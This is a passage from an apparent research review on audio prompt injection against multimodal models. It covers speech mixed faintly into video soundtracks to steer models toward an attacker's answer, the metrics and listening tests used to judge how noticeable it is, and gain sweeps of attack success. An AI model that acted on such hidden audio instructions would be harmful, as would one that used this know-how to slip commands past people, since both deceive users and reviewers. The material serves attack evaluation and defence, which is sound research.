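Entropy is low when a few cells hold most of the power and high when many cells share it evenly. With four cells and natural logarithms, it is 1.39 if the shares are equal and 0 if one cell holds everything. Adding a voice to a recording of a single whistle spreads the power out and raises the entropy, but adding the same voice to steady rain can concentrate the power and lower it. For soundtracks between these extremes, the entropy may hardly change even though the voice is obvious. Rearranging the cells doesn't change the entropy, so it can't be used to tell which words were spoken.

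Spectral flatness describes one frame at a time:

flatness of a frame = geometric mean of the band powers / arithmetic mean of the band powers

For n bands, the geometric mean is the nth root of their product. A frame with equal power in every band has a flatness of 1, and a pure tone has a flatness near 0. Four bands with powers of 16, 1, 1 and 1 have a geometric mean of 2 and an arithmetic mean of 4.75, which gives 0.42. Chen and Ghadiyaram average the flatness over all frames and then compare the two recordings:

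flatness shift = |average flatness(mixed) − average flatness(original)|

Multiplying all the powers in a frame by the same factor leaves its flatness unchanged, so once the voice dominates a frame, making it louder changes that frame's flatness very little. A nearly silent frame also counts as much in the average as a loud one. The flatness shift can therefore depend more on how many frames contain the voice than on how loud the voice is.

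### CLAP variance

CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) trains a model to match sounds with descriptions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, built LAION-CLAP, the model family that Chen and Ghadiyaram use. It has one encoder for audio and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Training moves a recording's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other recordings' captions. Sounds that people would describe in similar words should therefore have similar embeddings.

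Chen and Ghadiyaram cut each soundtrack into windows of fixed length and compute an embedding for each window. They then measure how much each of the numbers varies from window to window:

V = average, over all the numbers in the embedding, of each number's variance across windows

CLAP variance shift = |V(mixed) − V(original)|

V is high for a clip that moves from traffic to music to conversation and low for one with the same sound throughout. A brief phrase may raise V by making one window differ from its neighbours. A voice present in every window can have little effect, because shifting all windows by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged. For example, if one number in the embedding is 0.2 in the first of two windows and 0.6 in the second, its variance is 0.04. If the voice raises both by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is still 0.04.

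Comparing each mixed window with the same window of the original would show that change. The result would still depend on the model, and researchers continue to train CLAP models on larger datasets, as in *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026). Two CLAP figures are comparable only if they come from the same model and the same window length.

### Target recall

None of the measures so far takes account of words. For that, Chen and Ghadiyaram run the mixed soundtrack through Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, and look for the name of the attacker's answer in the transcript:

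target recall = words of the target's name found in the transcript / words in the target's name

They average this over clips. A word counts if it matches exactly, differs only in being singular or plural, or has a spelling similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tolerance makes sense because a recogniser often gets a faint word slightly wrong, but it allows more errors in long words than in short ones. If similarity is the share of letters left unchanged, "house" scores 0.8 against "horse" and counts as a match, while "cap" scores about 0.67 against "cat" and does not.

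Such a rule could also find the target in recordings where nobody added it. Chen and Ghadiyaram checked the clean soundtracks of MMA-Bench, where the targets are short names, and found the target words in at most 0.2% of clips, so false matches have almost no effect on their results there. On WorldSense, the target is a whole spoken answer option, and its common words could easily occur by chance in the videos' own speech. A test there would need to subtract the recall on clean clips from the recall on attacked clips.

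Because the formula counts only the words of the target's name, a transcript can contain the rest of the injected sentence and still score zero if the recogniser mishears the one word that counts. A person reading that transcript would see at once that something had been added. Comparing whole transcripts avoids this problem. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, a defence that compares transcripts before and after altering a recording, use the character error rate:

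character error rate = edit distance / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one transcript into the other. If the original transcript is "good morning" and the mixed one is "good morning horse", the distance is 6. Dividing by the 18 characters in the mixed transcript gives a rate of 33%. In a 3,000-character narration, the same addition gives only 0.2%, so this measure dilutes a short phrase just as whole-clip SNR does. The rate also rises when the added voice garbles the original speech, even if none of the injected words appear in the transcript.

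A recogniser's failure to transcribe a voice is weak evidence that people cannot hear it. Carlini and Wagner showed that adding noise designed for the purpose can make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing from a recording of speech. Ordinary background noise and overlapping talkers can also cause a recogniser to fail. Target recall is most useful as an estimate of what a transcript check with the same recogniser would reveal.

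### Cancellation and disagreement

For the entropy, flatness and CLAP shifts, Chen and Ghadiyaram average the differences over clips before taking the absolute value. Someone who applied the formulas clip by clip and then averaged would get a different number:

reported shift = |average of (mixed − original)|

average size of the shift = average of |mixed − original|

The reported entropy shift is an average of signed changes, so increases in some clips cancel decreases in others. If the voice raises the entropy of a whistling clip by 0.5 and lowers that of a rainy clip by 0.5, the reported shift is 0, although the average size of the change is 0.5. The reported shift can never exceed that average size, and a small value could mean that the voice changed little or that it changed different clips in opposite directions. RMS increase is also a signed average, but adding an uncorrelated voice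 nearly always raises the RMS, so little cancels.

This makes the most striking disagreement in their results harder to interpret. High volume is the most conspicuous setting by RMS increase, target recall and spectral entropy. The rankings by flatness and CLAP variance differ from this one and from each other. Playing the phrase four times produced the largest flatness shift of any setting but the smallest CLAP shift.

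The formulas offer a possible explanation. Repetition puts speech into more frames, and flatness gives every frame equal weight. Repetition also spreads the voice more evenly over the windows, which may leave the variance between them nearly unchanged. Cancellation between clips could produce the same small CLAP shift, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the averages alone. Under either explanation, the small shift is not evidence that people would overlook a phrase they heard four times.

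Chen and Ghadiyaram also rescale the five measures and average them into a single score. The score agrees with RMS increase and target recall, but this adds little support because the score includes both. Equal weighting also lets a small CLAP shift offset a high target recall, even though a transcript containing the attacker's word is much more direct evidence of exposure.

### How well automatic measures match human ratings

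The largest comparison with human judgement here comes from *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered 10-second clips from 1,000 music tracks in six ways, producing 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. At least five of the 200 volunteers rated the similarity of each pair on a five-point scale. In a second task, volunteers heard two altered versions of a clip and chose the one closer to the original.

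The researchers then compared the human scores with automatic ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Against the five-point ratings, SNR reached only 0.18. Correlations with the choices between pairs were somewhat higher:

| Measure | Correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|
| Three measures designed for speech | 0.21 to 0.27 |
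| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q, based on a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance, which compares spectrograms | 0.32 |
| Fréchet audio distance, using embeddings from MERT, a music model | 0.44 |
| The researchers' own trained model | 0.65 |

Even the best existing measure was a poor substitute for listeners. The researchers' own model did better, but they trained it on 80% of the rated data and tested it on the remaining 20%, which contained the same six kinds of alteration. It might do much worse on a kind that wasn't in its training data.

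The six alterations were three kinds of noise and changes of pitch, speed and dynamic range, so none of them added speech. SNR is especially misleading for pitch and speed changes, because slightly speeding up a song puts the two waveforms out of step and produces a huge difference between recordings that sound much alike. SNR may therefore do better on injected speech, which leaves the original waveform in place. But people are practised at picking out voices and words, and SNR doesn't account for this. The study gives good reason to distrust an untested measure, but it doesn't show which measure would work best for added voices. In the University of the Basque Country's *How to fool audio models for AI*, Vadillo expects different types of audio to require different metrics.

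### Which measures to report together

A study of injected speech should report the SNR over the seconds in which the voice plays and the change in level, in decibels, over the whole clip. The SNR shows how strong the voice is compared with the sound covering it. The change in level also reflects how much of the clip the voice fills, so it rises with repetition even when the SNR does not. The lowest SNR in any 400-millisecond stretch is also worth reporting, because a voice is most exposed when the sound covering it pauses. K-weighted levels are better for comparing different voices or speech synthesisers, whose power may lie at different frequencies.

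Target recall belongs beside these figures, along with the recogniser's name and the recall on clean clips. Reporting both strength and recall is useful because one can be high while the other is low. A casual listener may miss a weak voice with high recall, but it would show up in a transcript. If the voice is strong but recall is low, a person might hear someone talking without making out the words, while a transcript check finds nothing. For long injected sentences, the character error rate over the stretch where the voice plays would count additions that target recall leaves out.

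Reporting the entropy, flatness and CLAP shifts is optional. They can help show how settings differed in their effect on the sound, but no published test links any of them to whether people notice an added voice. A claim that listeners would miss the voice needs ratings from people who heard clips made with those settings. Reports that include the shifts should give the average absolute change per clip as well as the signed average, so that readers can see whether increases and decreases cancelled out.

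## Measuring what listeners notice and understand

An experimenter can ask listeners whether anything in a clip sounds odd, whether someone has added a voice, or what the added voice says. The same clip can get very different results depending on the question. A listener may notice a faint murmur but take it for a bad recording, or may hear a second speaker without catching a word.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, tested whether listeners noticed anything abnormal and whether they could make out the words. They added optimised perturbations to two pieces of music so that DeepSpeech transcribed a chosen phrase from a microphone recording of the music played through a loudspeaker. For each of six altered clips, 25 people listened online three times. After the first play, they said whether they had heard anything abnormal. The researchers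 then told them that the clip contained a voice and asked what words, if any, they could hear. After the third play, listeners picked from a list of eight phrases or said they couldn't tell.

In Yakura and Sakuma's test, between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, and some compared it to birdsong or a bad phone line. Nobody wrote down the phrase. When given a list of eight phrases, listeners named one in 46 of 150 answers and were right in six of those 46 (13%), about the same as random guessing (12.5%). The same results could therefore support a claim that nobody understood the attack or a claim that up to 56% of listeners noticed something wrong. However, Yakura and Sakuma describe no unaltered clips in the test, and some listeners might have called the original music abnormal too.

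These perturbations need not resemble speech, so it is no surprise that people could not make out words. Injected speech has words to find.

### The study of injected speech at seven volumes

Chen and Ghadiyaram showed short videos to 16 people, who reported for each video whether they thought someone had added a voice and how much of its speech they had understood. They gave 180 ratings, based on 30 different videos. In each rating, the video was either unchanged or had speech added at one of seven gains: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 2. The published percentages are consistent with an even split over these eight conditions, with 22 or 23 ratings each. For example, 22.7% is 5 of 22 and 34.8% is 8 of 23.

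| Gain | Noticed rate | 95% interval for noticed rate | Understood at least some words | Understood all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% (5 of 22) | 10–43% | 13.6% (3) | 0% (0) |
| 0.1 | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 19–55% | 8.7% (2) | – |
| 0.25 | 69.6% (16 of 23) | 49–84% | 34.8% (8) | 4.3% (1) |
| 0.5 | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 79–99% | 91.3% (21) | – |
| 2 | 100% (23 of 23) | 86–100% | 100% (23) | 82.6% (19) |

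The counts are inferred from the percentages. A dash marks a rate missing from the written results, which also omit all rates for gains of 0.01 and 0.025.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, where p is the observed share, n is the number of ratings and z is 1.96:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. At gain 2, where listeners noticed the voice in all 23 ratings, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's formula puts the lower end at 86%.

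The gap between noticing a voice and understanding it was widest at gain 0.25. Listeners reported a voice in 16 of 23 ratings, some words in eight and all the words in one. The understood rate is therefore 34.8% if understanding means hearing some of the words, or 4.3% if it means hearing all of them. Hearing some of the words may be enough to reveal an attack that works by naming one object. The share of ratings reporting some words was slightly lower at gain 0.1 than at 0.05, but the difference is a single rating.

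Chen and Ghadiyaram describe speech at gain 0.1 as imperceptible to most people. That is a fair summary of the 23 ratings, but the interval reaches 55%, so the true noticed rate could be above half. The intervals for 0.05 and 0.1 overlap too much to show whether doubling the gain made any difference to listeners. The rise in the noticed rate from gain 0.1 to 0.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

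Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if every rating were independent. With 16 participants, at least six of the 22 ratings at gain 0.05 came from someone who had already rated another clip at that gain. If each person always gave the same answer, the 22 ratings would carry no more information than 16 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 9–47%. Ratings of the same video are also related, since a noisy soundtrack may hide the voice from everyone.

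A low noticed rate per rating is also less likely to keep an attack hidden when many people will watch. If each viewer had an independent 22.7% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of ten viewers would notice would be 1 − 0.773¹⁰, or about 92%. Viewers' chances aren't actually independent, because some clips hide the voice better than others, and casual viewers may be less alert than study participants. An attack in a widely watched video still needs a far lower noticed rate to stay hidden than one in a clip that one person will play once.

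Listeners reported for themselves whether they understood the phrase and didn't have to write it down, so someone who confidently misheard it could count as having understood it. The study's description also omits the playback level and whether listeners wore headphones, both of which could greatly affect the results for a voice at gain 0.05.

### False alarms and the sensitivity index d′

People sometimes report an added voice when there is none. A video may contain an off-screen narrator or a muffled conversation, and a participant who knows the study is about added voices may well suspect that this voice was added. A "yes" is a hit if the clip was altered and a false alarm if it was unchanged. From the noticed rate alone, researchers can't tell whether participants heard well or were just inclined to say yes.

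Signal detection theory, a standard approach in the study of perception, separates the two. It supposes that each clip leaves the listener with an impression of how suspicious it sounds, and that impressions of unchanged clips follow a bell curve. Impressions of altered clips follow the same curve shifted upwards. The listener says "yes" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. A cautious person sets a high threshold and gets fewer hits but also fewer false alarms. The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and under these assumptions it does not depend on the threshold:

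d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means listeners cannot tell altered clips from unchanged ones. A listener with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.

An older study of optimised perturbations shows how much false alarms matter. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues altered audiobook recordings so that the speech recogniser Lingvo would transcribe other sentences. They tried to hide the changes beneath louder sounds at nearby frequencies. Online listeners with headphones heard one clip at a time and said whether it had any background noise, such as static, echoes or people talking. A second round used perturbations that also had to survive simulated room echoes.

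| Altered clips | "Noise" on altered clips | "Noise" on clean clips | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, Carlini and Wagner's method | 66% | 19% | 1.3 |
| First round, designed to be imperceptible | 23% | 19% | 0.1 |
| Second round, designed to be imperceptible and survive echoes | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. In the first round, 23% of listeners heard noise in the new examples, about the same as the share who noticed injected speech at gain 0.05. Listeners reported noise in clean clips at a similar rate. The examples in the last row were also designed to be imperceptible, but listeners could easily tell them from clean recordings.

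False alarms on clean clips fell from 19% in the first round to 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues think that hearing obviously noisy examples in the second round made the clean clips easier to recognise. Using a false-alarm rate from another session can therefore distort d′. With the first round's rate, d′ for the last row would be 1.8. The d′ values are also approximate because the calculation pools many listeners, who may have had different thresholds.

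Chen and Ghadiyaram included unchanged clips, which received 22 ratings if the eight conditions were evenly filled, but their written results give no false-alarm rate. This hardly matters at gain 2, where nobody would expect a false-alarm rate near 100%, but it matters a lot at 0.05. If listeners reported a voice in four of those 22 ratings, d′ would be about 0.2 and the faint voice would have been almost undetectable. If they did so in only one, d′ would be about 0.9, and some of the five hits would probably reflect real hearing. The speech at this gain still changed some of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers, so the false-alarm rate affects whether the setting counts as an attack that people can't hear or one that they often miss.

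### Single clips, pairs and transcription

Playing one clip at a time best matches how a viewer or moderator hears audio, since they normally have no original for comparison, but it can miss differences that are audible side by side. When Qin and colleagues played the original next to a first-round example designed to be imperceptible, listeners picked out the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When listeners heard single clips, their responses to the same kind of example did not differ significantly from their responses to clean audio.

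Asking listeners which of two clips is the original removes most of the problem with thresholds, because they have to choose one. Another version of the test asks whether the two clips are identical, so it must include some pairs that are. Qin and colleagues' listeners reported a difference in 24% of pairs containing a first-round example, but also in 15% of identical pairs, so the full 24% can't be counted as detection.

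Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, used several of these designs with the same 25 listeners, who were colleagues and friends. Their least noticeable perturbations gave these results:

| Task | Altered recordings | Unaltered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a single clip is clean | 36% called clean | 82% called clean |
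| Judge whether a pair is identical | 44% called identical | 90% called identical |
| Pick the original from a pair | 80% correct | – |

On single clips, this gives a d′ of about 1.3. All the listeners also transcribed the original speech correctly, whatever had been added to it. The researchers told them to note any words in the background. Only three reported hearing any, and one of those three correctly identified a single word of the attacker's phrase. Here too, almost nobody understood the attacker's phrase, although many people noticed that something was wrong.

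One avoidable flaw in the survey was that its audio player showed a small picture of each waveform, which could have given listeners a visual clue. But Ettenhofer and colleagues sensibly put the tasks that teach people what an attack sounds like towards the end.

Including identical pairs in a listening test helps only if the analysis separates them from the altered pairs. In *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) played 30 pairs of clips to each of 35 people. Nine pairs were identical, and the other 21 contained a small perturbation meant to fool a network that rates speech quality. Nobody judged more than 17 of the 30 pairs correctly. Because guessing would give 15 on average, the researchers concluded that everyone was probably guessing.

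That conclusion doesn't follow from the totals. Suppose a listener calls eight pairs different, all of them altered, and calls the rest identical, including the nine that really are. The listener scores 17 out of 30, which looks like guessing, but eight pairs picked at random would all be altered only 3.5% of the time. A listener who hears no differences and always answers "identical" would score 9. The results for each pair are better evidence. No more than ten of the 35 listeners called any one pair different, and one of the two pairs that reached ten was identical.

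*The impacts of training on change deafness and build-up in a flicker task* reviews experiments in which people fail to notice large changes between two versions of a sound scene, including the addition of a new sound. This can happen with as few as four sound sources. In a paired test, a listener who calls two clips identical may therefore have been able to hear the added voice but failed to compare the right part of the scene. Letting people replay the clips should reduce such misses.

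The choice of clips affects the results of a listening test, as does the task. Vadillo and Santana argue that researchers have put more effort into creating perturbations than into finding out whether and how people notice them. In their own study, 36 people rated perturbations on several factors, according to *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on the security research site SoS-VO. The University of the Basque Country adds that perturbations are easier to notice in some parts of a clip than in others. Injected speech is probably easiest to notice in pauses, so a test that uses mostly clips without pauses could make the same voice seem harder to notice.

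### Listeners who are busy or unsuspecting

Participants in most of these tests were told what to listen for or could work it out. Someone who has just answered a question about added voices will listen for one in the next clip, while someone using a phone assistant is focused on another task.

Liu and colleagues tested this situation with 20 volunteers from their laboratory, ten men and ten women aged 20 to 40, who had all passed a hearing check. Each volunteer asked a Doubao AI smartphone to check the weather and plan a route while the researchers played a competing command. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take. Each completed ten trials with each of three kinds of attack, for 600 judgements in all. Sessions took place indoors and outdoors. The researchers separately recorded whether volunteers noticed anything abnormal (awareness) and whether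 they understood the command (comprehension).

Few volunteers noticed or understood commands carried on ultrasound. Distorted commands, such as speech broken into pulses, often drew attention because they sounded abrupt. When commands were in a dialect or a foreign language, volunteers could notice a voice without understanding the command. Liu and colleagues show the rates in a chart but describe these differences only in words, so their size is hard to state precisely.

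The last result depends on who is in the room. A bystander who speaks the dialect would understand the command perfectly well. The study also describes no trials without an attack, and outdoors a volunteer could easily report an abnormal sound that had nothing to do with the researchers. The 600 judgements are worth less than they appear, too. If m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between one person's answers, the usual correction divides the number of judgements by

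1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten trials per person and a correlation of 0.3 between judgements by the same person, the 200 judgements for one kind of attack carry about as much information as 54 independent ones.

Inattentional deafness is the failure to hear an audible sound while concentrating on something else. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, asked people to search a display for a visual target while listening for a tone. When the items on the display were harder to tell apart, people became less sensitive to the tone. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because this held even when people reported on the tone before the visual target. It also held when the tone played on half the trials and people fully expected it.

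More prominent sounds can also go unnoticed. *The dual system model of distraction*, a review, describes an experiment in which people counted drumbeats in a piece of music that had an electric guitar solo in its last 20 seconds. Only one non-musician in the counting group noticed the guitar, while more than half of the non-musicians in the control group mentioned it. In an experiment closer to injected speech, people followed one of two conversations while a man walked through the scene repeating "I am a gorilla", and some didn't notice him.

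Researchers disagree about which kind of task makes people miss sounds. Raveh and Lavie produced the effect by making a visual task harder to see. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, which used a task resembling air traffic control, attributes missed sounds to mental effort, such as calculating a heading, and not to a busy display alone. A realistic test of injected speech should therefore give people something to think about as well as something to watch. Neither experiment hid a second voice in a soundtrack, so the results support the idea that busy listeners notice less, but they can't be used to calculate how much to adjust the measured rates of noticing.

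The 22.7% at gain 0.05 comes from people who were watching short videos and knew they would have to say whether a voice had been added. For a distracted user, that figure is more likely to be too high than too low. A suspicious reviewer who can replay the clip and turn it up might do considerably better than the participants.

### A recommended protocol

One session can test people as both unsuspecting and alert listeners if the unsuspecting part comes first. In that part, each participant watches a video and does an ordinary task that takes some thought, such as answering questions about the plot. The researcher then asks whether anything about the sound seemed unusual, and only after that whether the participant heard an added voice. Half of the participants should get an unchanged video. Because the questions reveal the study's purpose, each person can do this part only once, so it needs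 a large group.

Next, the experimenter tells listeners that some clips contain an added voice, then plays clips one at a time. After each clip, listeners say whether a voice was added, rate their confidence, and type any words they heard from it. Comparing the typed words with the script shows how often listeners caught some of the words, all of them, and the ones that name the attacker's answer. The same scoring on unchanged clips shows how often people produce those words by guessing. Some of the unchanged clips should contain natural background speech, so that listeners can't succeed just by reporting every extra voice.

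The task in which listeners compare pairs of clips should come last, because it teaches them what the injected speech sounds like. It simulates a reviewer who has managed to obtain the original recording. The two clips should be identical in about half the pairs, and the report should give the share that listeners called different separately for identical and altered pairs. Quality rankings, like the one *Dompteur* used for its defence, measure how good the audio sounds and can't replace any of these tasks.

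Across the group, every source video should appear at every gain and in its unchanged form, so that a quiet video carrying the loud voice doesn't distort the comparison. No listener should hear the same video twice in the single-clip series. Everyone should wear headphones at a fixed playback level, with the waveform display hidden and the same replay rule. A few clips with an obvious answer will identify people who aren't listening.

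For a noticed rate near 23%, about 70 independent ratings per gain would reduce the margin of error to roughly ten points either way. The simplest way to get them is to have 70 people each rate one clip at every gain. Unchanged clips should get more ratings than any single gain, because every d′ depends on them. A common rule for comparing several conditions with one control is to give the control more ratings than each condition by a factor of the square root of the number of conditions. With seven gains, that factor is about 2.6, so the unchanged clips would need roughly 185 ratings.

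The results should include the counts behind every percentage, the false-alarm rate and d′ for each gain. If a rate is 0% or 100%, d′ becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of "yes" ratings and 1 to the total number of ratings, for both the altered and the unchanged clips, before calculating d′. Intervals should account for repeated ratings by the same person and of the same video, for example by using a statistical model with separate terms for person and video. Publishing the individual ratings would let others check whether a low noticed rate came from a voice that nobody could hear well or one that a few listeners noticed every time.

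## How volume changes success and detection

Louder injected speech is easier to hear and transcribe, and usually more effective. The increase in effectiveness depends on the range of gains, the voice, the soundtrack and the task. Experimenters measure it with a gain sweep, mixing the same speech into the same recordings at several gains and asking the model the same questions each time.

### Running a gain sweep

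Speech synthesisers differ in loudness, so a gain of 0.5 doesn't specify how loud the speech is unless its level at gain 1 is known. The first step is to scale every spoken phrase to the same loudness and report that level. Broadcasters' reference level is a convenient choice, and Designing Sound's *Loudness and Metering Part 2* (2013) gives the European one as −23 LUFS (also called LKFS). A gain of 0.5 would then mean speech at about −29 LUFS, whichever synthesiser is used.

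When injected speech is added at the same level to every clip, it is louder relative to some soundtracks than others. Testers can instead set the speech to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio in every clip. A fixed level imitates an attacker who adds the same file to many videos, while a fixed ratio imitates one who adjusts the volume for each video. A fixed ratio also shows more clearly how the model responds, because the speech is about equally audible in all the clips tested at each ratio.

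The gains tested should rise by a constant factor. Doubling from 1/32 to 8 gives nine settings, each 6 dB above the last. Adding a fixed amount each time would crowd the settings together at the loud end, since going from 1 to 2 adds 6 dB but going from 3 to 4 adds only 2.5 dB.

The sweep also needs a muted condition, which goes through the same mixing and saving steps with the gain at 0. If the model's answers to the muted file differ from its answers to the original, the processing caused the difference, not the speech. Accuracy alone may not reveal such differences. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave models written questions accompanied by irrelevant audio. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of a set of arithmetic problems both with no audio and with five seconds of silence, but 10.16% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

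In the same study, accuracy fell as five seconds of noise got louder, from −60 to −40 to −20 dBFS (decibels relative to the largest value a digital file can hold). A loud voice might therefore lower accuracy partly because of its volume. Playing a harmless sentence at the same gains would separate the effect of volume from the effect of the attacker's words.

The last check is for clipping. Digital audio has a maximum value, usually written as 1, and many audio programs distort the sound by cutting off any peak above it. The ITU standard includes guidelines for measuring the "true peak", because a wave can rise higher between two samples than at either of them. Designing Sound gives the European broadcasting limit as 1 dB below the maximum. If the loudest mix in a sweep exceeds the limit, the experimenter should turn down every mix by the same amount, including the muted one. Adjusting each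 mix separately would make the soundtrack quieter as the voice got louder, so the sweep would no longer test the voice's volume alone.

### Gains from 0.5 to 16

In one sweep on MMA-Bench with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Chen and Ghadiyaram raised the gain from 0.5 to 8, a 24 dB increase. As the gain rose, the increase in RMS grew from 0.004 to 0.158, and target recall rose from 51% to 92%.

The RMS increase grew about 40-fold while the gain grew 16-fold, as we would expect when powers add. For example, if a soundtrack has an RMS of 0.1 and the voice has an RMS of 0.05, mixing them raises the total by only 0.012. With a voice 16 times stronger, the increase is 0.706, about 60 times as much. Quiet speech therefore looks even less conspicuous when measured by RMS increase than when measured by gain.

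Target recall, the share of target words that the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed, was already 50% at gain 0.5, although the voice had barely changed the RMS. A transcript check would therefore still often detect an attack at that volume.

For this sweep, Chen and Ghadiyaram report the model's accuracy rather than an attack success rate. At gain 2, accuracy was 52.6% on audio questions and 63.4% on visual ones, an average of 58.0%. At gain 8, which is 12 dB louder, the average fell about five points to 52.9%. These figures can't be compared with the main test, where the model scored 46.60% on audio questions with no speech added. An attack is unlikely to improve accuracy, so the two runs must have differed in their questions or scoring.

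The loudest mixes may also have clipped, so some of the results at gain 8 may come from distorted speech. The paper reports no check for this. An RMS increase of 0.158 means the injected speech had an average RMS of at least 0.158 over the whole clip. If the phrase filled a fifth of the clip, its RMS while it played was at least 0.35. Peaks in speech are commonly four or more times the RMS, which would put them well above the clipping limit of 1.

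The sweep on WorldSense went from 0.5 to 16, a range of 30.1 dB, and does report attack success rates. Dividing the change in the rate by the change in level gives an average slope:

slope = (rate at highest gain − rate at lowest gain) / (20 × log₁₀(highest gain / lowest gain))

| Model | Clean rate in the main test | Attack success rate at gain 0.5 | Attack success rate at gain 16 | Average slope (points per dB) |
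|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.67% | 46.21% | 67.81% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.58% | 39.47% | 47.89% | 0.28 |

Accuracy fell from 31.35% to 19.31% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 41.64% to 35.02% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The attack had most of its effect at the lowest gain tested, 0.5. At that gain, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's attack success rate was 28.5 percentage points above its clean rate, and raising the volume by another 30 dB added only 21.6 points. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the increases were 24.9 and 8.4 points. The lowest gain was too high to show how quiet the voice must be before the attack stops working.

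The average slope uses only two end points, so it doesn't show the shape of the curve between them. A straight line can't continue indefinitely in either direction, because the rate can't pass 100% and should settle near the clean rate as the voice fades. In the main test, at gain 2, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was 60.57%. If that run is comparable, the rate rose by 1.2 points per dB between gains of 0.5 and 2, and by only 0.4 points per dB between 2 and 16. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate in the main test was 48.33%, slightly above its rate at gain 16, which would mean that turning the voice up beyond gain 2 didn't increase success. This comparison is only tentative, because Gemini's results have differed by almost 13 points between runs using the same form of script.

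### Very quiet speech

Chen and Ghadiyaram ran a separate sweep to match the gains in their listening study. They report Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's results on 1,385 WorldSense questions. Each video had the same speech and target at every gain. They also tested gains of 0.01, 0.025 and 0.5, but show those results only in a chart.

| Gain | Attack success rate | Rise above muted (points) | Slope from the previous gain (points per dB) |
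|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | 18.3% | – | – |
| 0.05 | 21.9% | 3.6 | – |
| 0.1 | 25.1% | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 32.3% | 14.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 54.7% | 36.4 | 1.2 |

The rise at gain 0.05 is small, at about 50 more questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer, but it is probably real. The 95% margin for a difference between two rates of this size would be about three points if the muted and attacked answers were unrelated, and asking the same questions both times normally makes it smaller. Listeners reported a voice in only 22.7% of ratings at this gain, but they heard different videos from the ones in this test, so the voice may have been more or less audible in their videos than in the model's.

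The slope more than doubles over the range. Together with the flattening at high gains, this suggests an S-shaped curve that is shallow where the voice is barely audible over the soundtrack, steepest somewhere in the middle, and shallow again once the voice is clearly audible. The published rates are sparsest in the steepest part, with none between gains of 0.25 and 2, a gap of 18 dB.

Success across the whole benchmark rises gradually with volume, but each answer could still flip abruptly at its own threshold if the thresholds are spread out. The 50 or so extra successes at gain 0.05 might come mostly from videos with quiet soundtracks, where less sound masks a faint voice. Publishing the signal-to-noise ratio and the answer for every clip would settle this, as would reporting the lowest gain at which each answer changes.

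It is tempting to join this sweep to the one from 0.5 to 16 and draw a single curve. That would be a mistake, because several other things changed between the two:

- The low-volume run used a voice from Piper, while the default setup uses one from Edge-TTS. The two programs may differ in loudness, so the same gain may mean different levels.
- The low-volume speech played only within the first half of each video, and the default is to repeat it to the end.
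- The low-volume results leave out 200 of the 1,585 questions.

A joined curve would be steepest by far between gain 0.25 and gain 0.5, where it would climb from 32.3% to 46.21%, or 2.3 points per dB. Some or all of that jump could come from the change of voice and the longer speech, so it may not mark the point at which the model begins to pick up the voice.

### How audio encoders handle level

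Part of the reason why a model can respond to such quiet speech lies in the way it prepares sound. Whisper's input stage is a well-documented example. Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen (2026), in *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization*, set out the calculation, and Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a page of software documentation, lists the same steps. Let F be the power in one frequency band during one short frame, and let L be the largest value of log₁₀ F anywhere in the recording. The number passed to the neural network is

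feature = (max(log₁₀ F, L − 8) + 4) / 4

The logarithm compresses large differences in power. The "max" raises any value more than 80 dB below the recording's peak to exactly 80 dB below it, and the rest of the formula shifts and shrinks the values to roughly between −1 and 1. The features in a recording can therefore span at most 2 units.

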